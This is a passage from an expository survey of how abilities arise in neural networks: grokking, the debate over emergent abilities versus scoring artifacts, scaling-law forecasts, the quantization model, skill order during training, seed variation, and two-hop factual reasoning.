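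### From toy networks to large ones

The addition network learned a compact algorithm, while Othello-GPT learned many local rules for working out the state of the board. Training conditions may explain some of the difference. The addition network made thousands of passes through a few thousand sums, during which weight decay favoured a solution with smaller weights, and a memorised list of answers was no use on sums it had not seen. In Othello, a narrow rule that works in almost every game adds very little to the training loss, so there is less pressure to replace it with a general one.

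The two networks show that training can produce identifiable parts, and that people can understand a network even when no single neuron has the ability they are trying to explain. The championship version of Othello-GPT also shows that a network can succeed on new cases without having one simple mechanism. Small networks cannot establish how common either outcome is in a model with billions of parameters and thousands of overlapping tasks.

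They also made the researchers' work unusually easy. Researchers recognised the waves in the addition network because they already knew the mathematics of circles, and they could train probes for the Othello board because a program can supply the true position after every move. Nobody has comparable mathematics or a comparable program for writing a good letter. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. Only measurements on language models can show whether hidden progress also precedes abrupt learning in them.

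Some of the findings seem to carry over to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traced both ordinary addition and questions about hours, months and weekdays to the same 28 neurons in this model, which again group by frequency. But the model first computes an ordinary sum, even for months, whereas the toy network would have computed the modular sum directly.

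## Sudden jumps in ability as models grow

Grokking is a jump in ability during the training of one network. A better-known claim is that ability also jumps between small and large language models. According to this claim, a much larger model can do a task that a small one cannot do at all, and nobody could have predicted this by studying the small one.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected published results for five families of language models. A family consists of models with the same design in several sizes, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA and PaLM. For each task, they plotted the models' scores against the amount of computation used in training. They counted an ability as emergent if the smaller models did no better than random guessing and the models above some threshold did much better. By contrast, the loss, which measures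 a model's error in predicting text, falls along smooth curves known as scaling laws, which have held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Most of the tests used few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples followed by a new question. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models of 70 to 280 billion scored clearly above it. Some ways of prompting showed the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, only began to help at around 100 billion parameters.

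Small models can be a misleading guide to what larger ones can do. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected that the design or the training objective was the cause, and proposed building a different kind of model. PaLM, which kept the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

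The most quoted example is three-digit addition. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reported that GPT-3 models with fewer than six billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right, while the model with 13 billion got 8% right and the model with 175 billion got 80%. Later summaries, including Krakauer and colleagues', instead give 1% for a model with six billion parameters.

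### All-or-nothing scoring

In these tests, a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this kind of scoring can produce a jump even when the models improve steadily.

If an answer takes k independent steps and each step is right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability pᵏ. For sums with four-digit answers, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets about 6% of sums right, because 0.5⁴ is about 0.06. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, it gets about 66% right.

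The same formula also works backwards. If all the answers had four equally hard digits, p would be the fourth root of the score:

| Parameters | Sums right | Implied p for each digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 0.32 |
| 13 billion | 8% | 0.53 |
| 175 billion | 80% | 0.95 |

The models are unevenly spaced in size, so the fair comparison is the gain per tenfold increase. The share of correct sums jumps, rising by about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase between the first two models and by about 64 between the last two. Over the same intervals, p rises by about 0.64 and then by about 0.37 per tenfold increase, so its gains shrink and it shows no jump.

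These values of p are inferred from the scores, not measured, and the assumptions are only roughly true. The sum 556 + 497 = 1053, an example from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has four digits, but some answers have three. With three digits, the two gains are 0.64 and 0.44, which supports the same conclusion. Carrying breaks the independence assumption. In the example, the units add up to 13, so a model that fails to carry the 1 gets the tens digit wrong even if it adds 5 and 9 correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the digits are not independent, but find that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

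The lowest score is a weak point, because "less than 1%" is only an upper limit. Another way to use the formula gets around this. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token is a power of the number of parameters N, and that p is e raised to minus the loss:

```
loss per token  =  (N/c)^α        (α is negative)
p               =  e^(−loss)
whole answer    =  pᵏ  =  e^(−k·loss)
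```

Minus the natural logarithm of the score should therefore fall as the same power of N, whatever k is. This value is 2.53 for the model with 13 billion parameters and 0.22 for the one with 175 billion. Extending the trend down to six billion parameters predicts a score of about 0.55%, which fits the reported "less than 1%". Two scores and an upper limit are too little data to confirm a power law, but they are compatible with steady improvement across this range of sizes.

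Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models that the public could query, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They first scored the answers as right or wrong, and the jump appeared. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With this measure, which gives partial credit, the models improved smoothly with size. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as pᵏ predicts. The same multiplication of probabilities matters for AI agents, whose long tasks can fail at any step.

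They also found that even the small models beat chance once the test had enough questions. A short test can easily hide this, because a model that gets 0.55% of sums right will more often than not get none right in a test of 100.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. Suppose a question has two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 45% to 55%. Its score on that question goes from 0 to 1, although the model has changed little. The Brier score avoids this by measuring the squared difference between the probability and the correct value of 1, which here falls from 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results, the jumps disappeared.

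They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks and the source of many of the claimed abilities. More than 92% of the claimed jumps there were measured by either multiple-choice grading or an exact match with the correct text. They also made jumps appear in image networks by choosing a harsh enough measure. For example, a network's reconstructions of images improved smoothly as it grew, but the share with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly.

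Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper is more cautious, saying that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and explicitly leaving open whether language models can have emergent abilities.

The formula lets us predict a whole from its parts, but those parts are digits of the answer, not components of the network. It would fit equally well whether the model adds column by column or uses waves, like the networks that learned modular addition. It also takes p as given. If p rises smoothly, all-or-nothing scoring explains why the curve is sharp, but the rise in p still needs an explanation.

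Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on what people want, so a smooth measure is not always the right one. Someone who needs a correct total, for example, can't use an answer with only three of its four digits right. For that user, the jump from 8% to 80% is real, though the analysis suggests that it was more predictable than it looked.

### Separate skills that multiply

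In arithmetic, researchers have to infer p from the score for the whole answer. Maya Okawa and colleagues avoided this problem in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) by designing a task with known component skills. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw simple objects with a requested shape, colour and size. The training images covered only some of these combinations.

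The models first memorised the training images and then learned the new combinations, starting with those that differed least from the training images. Success on a new combination depended on the product of the separate skills, so it stayed low until all of them were fairly good. For example, if errors are independent, a model that gets shape, colour and size each right half the time will get all three right in only 12.5% of its images. At 90% each, it will get all three right in 73%.

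Here the skills are defined independently of the composite ability, and the researchers could track each one during training. Tracking them could have let someone anticipate a jump that would have been surprising from the composite score alone. The result therefore supports the compositional account more strongly than the arithmetic does, but only for behaviour, since a model could draw the right colour and shape without having a separate mechanism for each.

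Okawa and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain jumps in large generative models. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Eric Michaud and others, in which language consists of many small subtasks that a network either has or has not learned. A larger network learns more of them, so it is more likely to have learned every subtask a given test requires. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal developed a related theory of how language skills combine. These ideas are difficult to apply to a real model because nobody has a list of the skills that, say, a law exam requires.

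### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they checked the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought scoring explained the jumps only partly, at most. Jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and the loss did not let them predict the model size at which a score would jump.

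The classification tasks are a weaker objection than they seemed, because multiple-choice grading can also create jumps. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave a better reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models by loss on general text instead of size, and included snapshots from the middle of training. On MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved. The same turning point appeared with two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score.

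Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. With this definition, models that differ in size or training time can be compared on one scale. Their result doesn't contradict the one for LaMDA, because the tasks are different and only some jumps disappear under a smooth measure.

A smooth measure can show gradual improvement only if there is some. If the probability of the right answer stays at 25% for every model below some size, any score based on that probability will be flat too. Researchers have proposed several reasons why a network might make no useful progress on a task up to some point and then begin to improve.

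One possible cause of sudden jumps is the number of layers in a model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong argument against the mirage explanation. The result shows that real thresholds in size can exist, but not that they cause the jumps in published benchmarks. For example, GPT-3 models of every size could do some arithmetic above chance, so missing layers cannot fully explain the jump in arithmetic.

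A threshold can also arise from the data. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial language in which entities have properties, and compared the learning process to percolation in physics. Suppose each entity and each property is a dot, and a line connects two dots whenever the training text contains that pair. At first the lines form small, separate clusters. Beyond a critical number of lines, the clusters merge and a single one includes a sizeable share of all the dots. In the analogy, the network can then infer whether an entity and a property go together, even if it has never seen that pair, because chains of known pairs connect them.

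If the lines appear at random, the threshold is roughly √(E × P), where E is the number of entities and P the number of properties. With 1,000 of each, it is about 1,000 of the million possible pairs. With four times as many properties, it is about 2,000. The threshold comes from the structure of the data, so rescaling the score would not remove it. Lubana and colleagues report that when they changed the data, the point at which their networks improved moved as the model predicts.

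Percolation is a classic case of emergence, because no single line creates the large cluster. But someone who knows only E and P can calculate where the threshold lies without simulating anything, so the threshold is not weakly emergent, even though it is real and abrupt. The calculation is possible because the researchers wrote the language themselves. Natural text contains many overlapping regularities, and nobody knows which matter for a given ability.

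A third explanation is competition between tasks. Developers can often teach a small model a task by training it further, so the model must be big enough to represent the solution. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ask why the model did not learn the task in the first place.

They studied a simplified network that learns many tasks at once and has room for only a fixed number of features. Each feature has a utility, which is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most useful ones. Suppose 95% of the training data comes from a common task and 5% from a rare one, and that in both tasks the contributions of successive features are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The best five features are:

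| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.050 |

A network with room for four features will learn nothing about the rare task, however much data it receives, but a network with room for five will start to learn it. The total loss falls a little with each additional feature, so it doesn't reveal that the network has gained a new ability.

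Huang and colleagues also examined how a small network loses what it learns about a rare task. They withheld the task for long periods, in one case 1,280 training steps, then briefly brought it back. Small networks learned some of the task each time but lost it again while training on the common tasks. Large networks already had all the features they needed for the common tasks, so training on those tasks changed them little, and what they learned about the rare task accumulated.

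The same pattern appeared in language models. Huang and colleagues trained openly available OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and mixed new tasks into the training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. This is good evidence that size can affect ability in a way that scoring does not explain. In the simplified network, the frequency and complexity of the tasks determine the size at which each feature appears, so that size can be predicted. The same calculation is not yet possible for an ordinary ability such as understanding legal documents, because nobody knows how many features it needs or how useful they are.

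Some supposed jumps may also share a cause. Krakauer and colleagues mention the proposal that larger models just get better at using the examples in a prompt and following instructions. Improvement in one general skill would then look like the sudden arrival of many separate abilities. This would be reuse, the third sign of composition, but it concerns behaviour and does not identify a component inside the model.

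### Forecasting abilities from scale

Wei and colleagues adapted their definition of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who applied Anderson's "more is different" to AI in a series of essays in 2022. Steinhardt argued that large quantitative changes often produce qualitative ones. For example, a chain reaction starts only when enough uranium is packed closely together. He concluded that future AI systems would probably be qualitatively different from existing ones, so extending current trends would not be enough to anticipate their abilities or risks.

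The conclusion is reasonable as a warning, but the uranium example also shows its limits. Physicists can calculate the critical mass from how many neutrons each fission releases and how likely they are to cause another fission. A qualitative change is unpredictable only if nobody knows the mechanism behind it or can measure the relevant quantities. That is often true of language models today, but it could change as researchers learn more.

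Some historical evidence supported Steinhardt's warning. Samuel Bowman, in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), writes that people discovered GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt only after its training, and its ability to reason step by step only several months after its public release. He also cites a forecasting exercise in which GPT-4 had, by early 2023, passed the consensus forecast for 2025 on the only measure with a reported result. Forecasters struggle to predict scores even on known tests, and they cannot predict scores on tests that nobody has thought of.

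Ganguli and colleagues compare total loss to climate and particular abilities to weather. Seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the temperature on a particular day. Similarly, the loss averages over an enormous variety of text, so performance on one task can change abruptly with little effect on the total.

Developers often forecast a large model's score on a task in two stages. They use a scaling law to predict the model's loss, then a second formula to predict the score from the loss. In one version, the score is y = a·e^(cx) + b, where x is the loss on a chosen body of text and a, b and c are estimated from small models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often such a formula works. They found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from an earlier study.

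Jumps are only one of the reasons why forecasts fail on the other 28 tasks, so the 61% figure is not the share of abilities that arrive in a jump. Scores leapt upwards on some of these tasks, but on others larger models did worse, scores rose and fell or were too noisy to follow, or there was no trend at all.

The details of a test also matter more than one might expect. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation. Which collection seemed better depended on whether they measured the loss on web text or on computer code. On another test, CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as the loss changed in one research project but improved steadily in another, and the two projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project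 seemed to show no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, and they expect that better methods may make forecasts more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design and the way they split text into tokens. The paper also notes that better measures reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it.

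If this holds up, the loss is a coarse-grained variable in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues, because someone who knows it can largely ignore the model's size and design when predicting its abilities. Its usefulness is limited, though, because the relationship between loss and ability changes with the training data and doesn't explain the mechanism. Forecasts based on loss also extrapolate without using information about the network's parts, so their success is not evidence for composition, and their failure is only weak evidence for emergence.

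The scores of successive commercial models do not form a scaling curve, because the models differ in data, fine-tuning, RL and surrounding software as well as size. A steep rise in their scores therefore need not be an effect of size. Wei and colleagues compared models within one family, which differed mainly in size and training computation, and even then they warned that size was not the only factor. For example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, possibly because of better data.

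## The order in which skills appear during training

Developers can save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Some publish them, so anyone can test them in sequence and find out when an ability appeared. The loss usually falls smoothly over the whole run. If individual abilities arrive in jumps, something must explain why the jumps do not show up in the total loss.

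### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the jumps are simply too small and too numerous to see. In their model, a network learns a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm. The model makes three assumptions:

1. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and its performance depends on which skills it has.
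2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies of the skills follow a power law. The k-th skill helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive number.

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the avoidable loss that remains after n skills is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills still missing:

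```
remaining loss  ∝  sum of 1/k^(α+1) over all k > n  ≈  1/(α·n^α)
```

With α = 1, for example, the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Avoidable loss remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

Once a network has learned at least ten skills, each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. The hundredth skill removes only 0.006% of the original avoidable loss, too little to notice in the total. If all skills need about the same number of parameters, the number of skills grows in proportion to network size, and the loss follows a scaling law. Real loss curves are much flatter than the one in this example. For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083, so ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by only about 17%.

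They first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each input named a subtask and gave 100 random bits. Each subtask had its own set of three bits, and the network had to say whether those bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With more data or more neurons, the networks went abruptly from failing a subtask to solving it, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. The mechanism therefore works, at least on data designed to suit it.

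The pattern is less clear in language. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss dropped suddenly on a few tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once, much as many genes influence a person's height. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any gradual curve could consist of many tiny jumps. They concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation and that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

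They also looked for the skills themselves. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated how a change to each parameter would affect the prediction, and grouped tokens whose predictions would be affected in similar ways. In one group, the tokens all continued a numerical sequence. Many of the groups made sense, though most consisted of predictions of the same token. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. The two agree because the measurement is uncertain by at least 0.2, but that uncertainty also makes this a weak test.

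If the model is correct, developers could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. But this method treats skills as independent, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy, in which some skills depend on others, might be more realistic. The model also usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with additional training steps, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025).

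### An order that different models share

If complex skills depend on simpler ones, the simpler ones should appear first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks, which chain simple ones together. The simple tasks include copying a string, putting a verb in its -ing form, translating a word and naming a country's capital. One composite task is to put a verb in its -ing form and then in capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". The researchers built the composite tasks themselves, so they knew in advance which simple tasks each one combined.

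The study used checkpoints of open models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, from four families trained on different data, and followed each model for up to a trillion tokens. It mainly dated a task's appearance to the first checkpoint with more than 80% of answers right. Copying and working out whom a pronoun refers to came early, followed by changing between capital and lowercase letters, then forming plurals and -ing forms, then translation, and finally harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks.

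Liu and colleagues compared models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. (The paper's text lists nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, the number in the table of correlations.) Some tasks have a dozen questions or fewer, so a model could pass the threshold early by luck. But the average was still 0.79 when models had to pass the threshold at three checkpoints in a row, so luck does not explain the agreement.

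The choice of threshold matters much more. When Liu and colleagues instead measured when a model reached 50% or 80% of its own best score on a task, the average correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50. They argue that this definition is misleading, because a model that never gets more than 10% right reaches half of its best score at 5%, while still being bad at the task. This objection is fair, but the fixed threshold is also biased. Tasks that a model never learns tie for last place in its ranking, which raises the correlation between models that fail at the same hard tasks. Some of the 0.81 correlation therefore probably comes from models failing at the same tasks, not from their learning the rest in the same order.

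The evidence that components come first is weaker than the correlation. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three it appeared before both. The paper does not define a case. The total is twice the number of composite tasks, but a case cannot be a pair of one composite and one component, because each of the three categories compares a composite with both its components. The cases also cannot cover every composite in every model, because there would then be more than 340.

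The 54 may include some easy successes, because twelve of the 38 composites end with spelling a word backwards. The models hardly ever managed that, so these composites had little chance of appearing too early. But some of the exceptions may come from the test questions. The three strongest all involve picking out a first letter. In the example of the simple task, the model has to give the first letter of a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, which may be easier. Some composites also have shortcuts. A model asked to translate "hello" into Spanish and give the first letter can answer "h" without knowing "hola".

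### What the components leave out

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. They summarised each task as a vector, usually the average of the model's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer. The predicted curve for a composite was a weighted sum of the curves for other tasks, with weights that depended on how similar the vectors were. For the 26 composites they tested, the average squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. On average, the predicted accuracy was off by about 10 percentage points.

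This shows that the internal similarity of two tasks is informative about how the model learned them, which nobody could have known from the scores alone. It is not quite a forecast, since the vectors come from questions the model already answers correctly.

When Liu and colleagues made the predictions from the simple tasks alone, the average error rose in all nine models, by 13.5 points on average, to about 24. But in two of the models, the squared correlation improved slightly. Squared correlation measures only whether two curves have the same shape, so in those models the predictions matched the curve's shape well but were at the wrong height.

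A likely reason is that composites share a difficulty that no simple task has. To turn "run" into "RUNNING" or "child" into "CHILDREN", a model has to use the result of one operation as the input to another without writing that result down. A model that can form plurals and write in capitals may still fail at this. The curve for one composite then shows when the model learned to join operations, which helps to predict the curve for the other. On this reading, joining operations is an additional skill beyond the component skills.

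There are at least two less interesting explanations. First, leaving out the composites removes the tasks most similar to the one being predicted, such as translating into Spanish and capitalising when the target is translating into French and capitalising. Dropping an equal number of tasks at random would show how much of the increase comes from having fewer tasks to learn from. Second, the method only adds curves together, whereas Maya Okawa and colleagues found that an image model's success on a new combination depended on the product of its separate skills. If the predictions are wrong because they leave out this multiplication, the components do supply the structure after all, and the method combines them in the wrong way.

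*From Copying to Composition* (2026) provides better evidence that joining is a separate step. The models had to produce a combination of a word stem and an ending that was missing from the prompt. OLMo-2-7B, which Liu and colleagues also studied, could copy the right stem, work out what each feature contributed, and reproduce the combinations in the prompt hundreds of billions of tokens before it ranked the missing combination first. Someone who tested only those skills would have expected success far too early. At early checkpoints, the model tended to copy the nearest ending. Its accuracy on a test with four options rose above chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a second set of questions, both later than the period Liu and colleagues examined.

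### The same training, different outcomes

Even if skills appear in a stable order across models, two models with the same design, size and data can end up with different abilities because they were trained with different seeds. A seed is a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training data.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, using different random seeds. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly.

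Variation between runs can produce a jump on a graph even when nothing changes suddenly. Suppose that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size could easily see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another researcher using different seeds might see it appear at a different size. The average over many runs rises steadily. Zhao and colleagues observed the same pattern. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs had been growing gradually.

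There was also a real threshold at a smaller size, where good runs suddenly began to appear. It was three layers in one series of models and two attention heads per layer in another. Most runs at the threshold still failed, so training only one model per size can make the minimum size look much larger than it is.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored the models by their loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, a measure that varies continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split. The sudden improvement that Wei and colleagues reported may therefore be real for an individual model, while the gradual improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues expected appears in the probability of success.

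Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions, then trained the resulting models further on that mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to zero. At 10%, the scores split into two groups, and above 20%, all the models scored around the level of guessing or better. A larger version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at or above that level with only 10%.

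A score near zero is worse than guessing and means that the model did not give a valid option. The models therefore differed mainly in their ability to answer in the right format, not in their knowledge of the 57 subjects. This fits the suggestion that one general skill can account for many apparent jumps.

In another experiment, models could learn either of two rules for turning a sentence such as "the dog that can swim has eaten" into a question. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb and say "has the dog that can swim eaten?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "can the dog that swim has eaten?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fitted both rules, and on other sentences that favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of those other sentences favoured the English rule, most six-layer models followed it on every test sentence, but some followed the cruder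 rule every time. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. As with the clock and pizza networks, a list of the parts in one network may not apply to another, even if the two agree on their training examples.

### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside a model when its performance jumps. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, on four simple tasks. In one, the prompt contains a sequence and then repeats all of it except the last item, which the model has to supply. In another, a sentence mentions John and Mary, and the model has to work out that Mary is the one receiving something.

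The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the sequence task, but all twenty models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

Baherwani and colleagues suspected that the attention heads had suddenly learned which positions to attend to. They gave the same prompt to the checkpoint just after the leap and the one before it. They then patched one head at a time, replacing its attention weights (how much it draws on each position) in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one and leaving the rest of the network alone. This showed which heads most raised the probability of the right answer.

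Patching up to 16 of these heads together brought out most of the ability in the earlier checkpoint. That checkpoint must already have been able to use the information, but its heads were attending to the wrong tokens. In the sequence task, one important head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the model needed both. In the sentence about John and Mary, a head that had attended mainly to "John" switched to "Mary". Patching more heads had a stronger effect, so no single head contained the ability.

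This is good evidence that a specific change to the parts produces the jump. But the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the answer, so it is less surprising that those heads affected it. It is more convincing that some of them have a recognisable function, such as looking one token back, which anyone could identify without knowing the answer. The earlier checkpoint also comes at most 1,000 steps before the later one, out of 143,000, so the experiment identifies the last part the model needed, not everything it had to learn first.

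Models only partly reuse the heads across different examples of the sequence task. In the largest models, Baherwani and colleagues found that two examples shared on average six of their 16 most important heads. That is several times the overlap expected by chance, but in one model the overlap was only two heads, barely more than chance. A model could also learn different examples at different times. Even the ability to copy a sequence therefore seems less unified than the quanta in Michaud and colleagues' theory.

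To find out why the right attention is hard to learn, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks. In one task, the model had to predict 16 bits from 16 random input bits. Each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped as the model learned one output bit after another. In the drop they examined most closely, two attention heads together found the three relevant input bits. Knowing only two of these bits doesn't help predict the output, because the third can always change it, so the model gets little indication that it is getting closer.

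When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct inputs from the start, the models learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a second task, the flat period grew with input length, and models with 512 cells to look at made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the same kind of push, they began to improve after about 100 steps. More attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for the right pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it soon. This would explain why larger models succeed earlier without assuming that the ability needs their full size.

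Different seeds learned the output bits in different orders because every bit contributes equally to the loss, which leaves the order to chance. This need not conflict with the stable order that Liu and colleagues found. Copying a string and solving a problem in several steps differ so much in frequency and difficulty that chance may rarely reverse their order. If so, the order should be stable across very different skills and random among similar ones. Repeating Liu and colleagues' tests on many seeds of the same model would test this.

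Emergence and composition describe different aspects of how a model learns to copy. The point at which a particular run learns to copy is weakly emergent, because the seed and the data determine it but researchers have to run the training to find out. The copying ability itself depends on attention heads whose role researchers can identify and test. Researchers cannot predict the timing of the jump in ability from these heads alone, and repeated runs give only a probability that it will happen by a certain point. So far, this evidence covers elementary tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

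## Answering a question that needs two facts

Answering "In what year was the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* born?" requires knowing that George Orwell wrote the book and that he was born in 1903. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Orwell the bridge because he connects the book with the year. In mathematical notation, the answer is g(f(x)), where x is the book, f gives a book's author, and g gives a person's birth year.

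These questions are useful in the dispute between the two accounts because researchers can test each fact separately before testing the combination. They also isolate a skill that Liu and colleagues' composite tasks seemed to require, using one result as the input to the next operation. A model that writes "The author is George Orwell" before giving the year can read the name back from its own text. If it has to give the year immediately, any chaining must happen inside the network. Developers who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning want to know how much of this chaining a model can do without writing it down.

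### The compositionality gap

Models often know both facts but cannot combine them. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap to measure this failure. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it can answer both halves separately. Without that restriction, the measure would include questions the model gets wrong because it lacks one of the facts. If a model knows 80% of the authors and 80% of the birth years, and the two kinds of knowledge are independent, it will know both for only about 64% of the books.

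*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides counts small enough to work through by hand. It tested three small models on 20 chains, such as Eiffel Tower → France → Paris:

| Model | First fact right | Second fact right | Two-hop question right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8/20 = 40% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 9/20 = 45% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 37% or 42% |

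The Llama model recalled both facts for 19 chains. If all 12 of its correct answers fall among those 19, the gap is 7/19, or 37%. If one of the 12 came from a chain whose first fact it didn't recall, the gap is 8/19, or 42%. Qwen got 14 right when the question was phrased differently, which would reduce its gap to 30%.

A typical error was to answer with the bridge. A model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might say "Denmark". It has apparently completed the first step but not the second, so a wrong answer can be evidence of a compositional process.

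A right answer, however, may involve no chaining. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could say "the United States" because the actress and the country often appear in the same texts. The study therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. This is hard to do thoroughly because nobody can search a commercial model's training data for every indirect mention.

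### Invented facts

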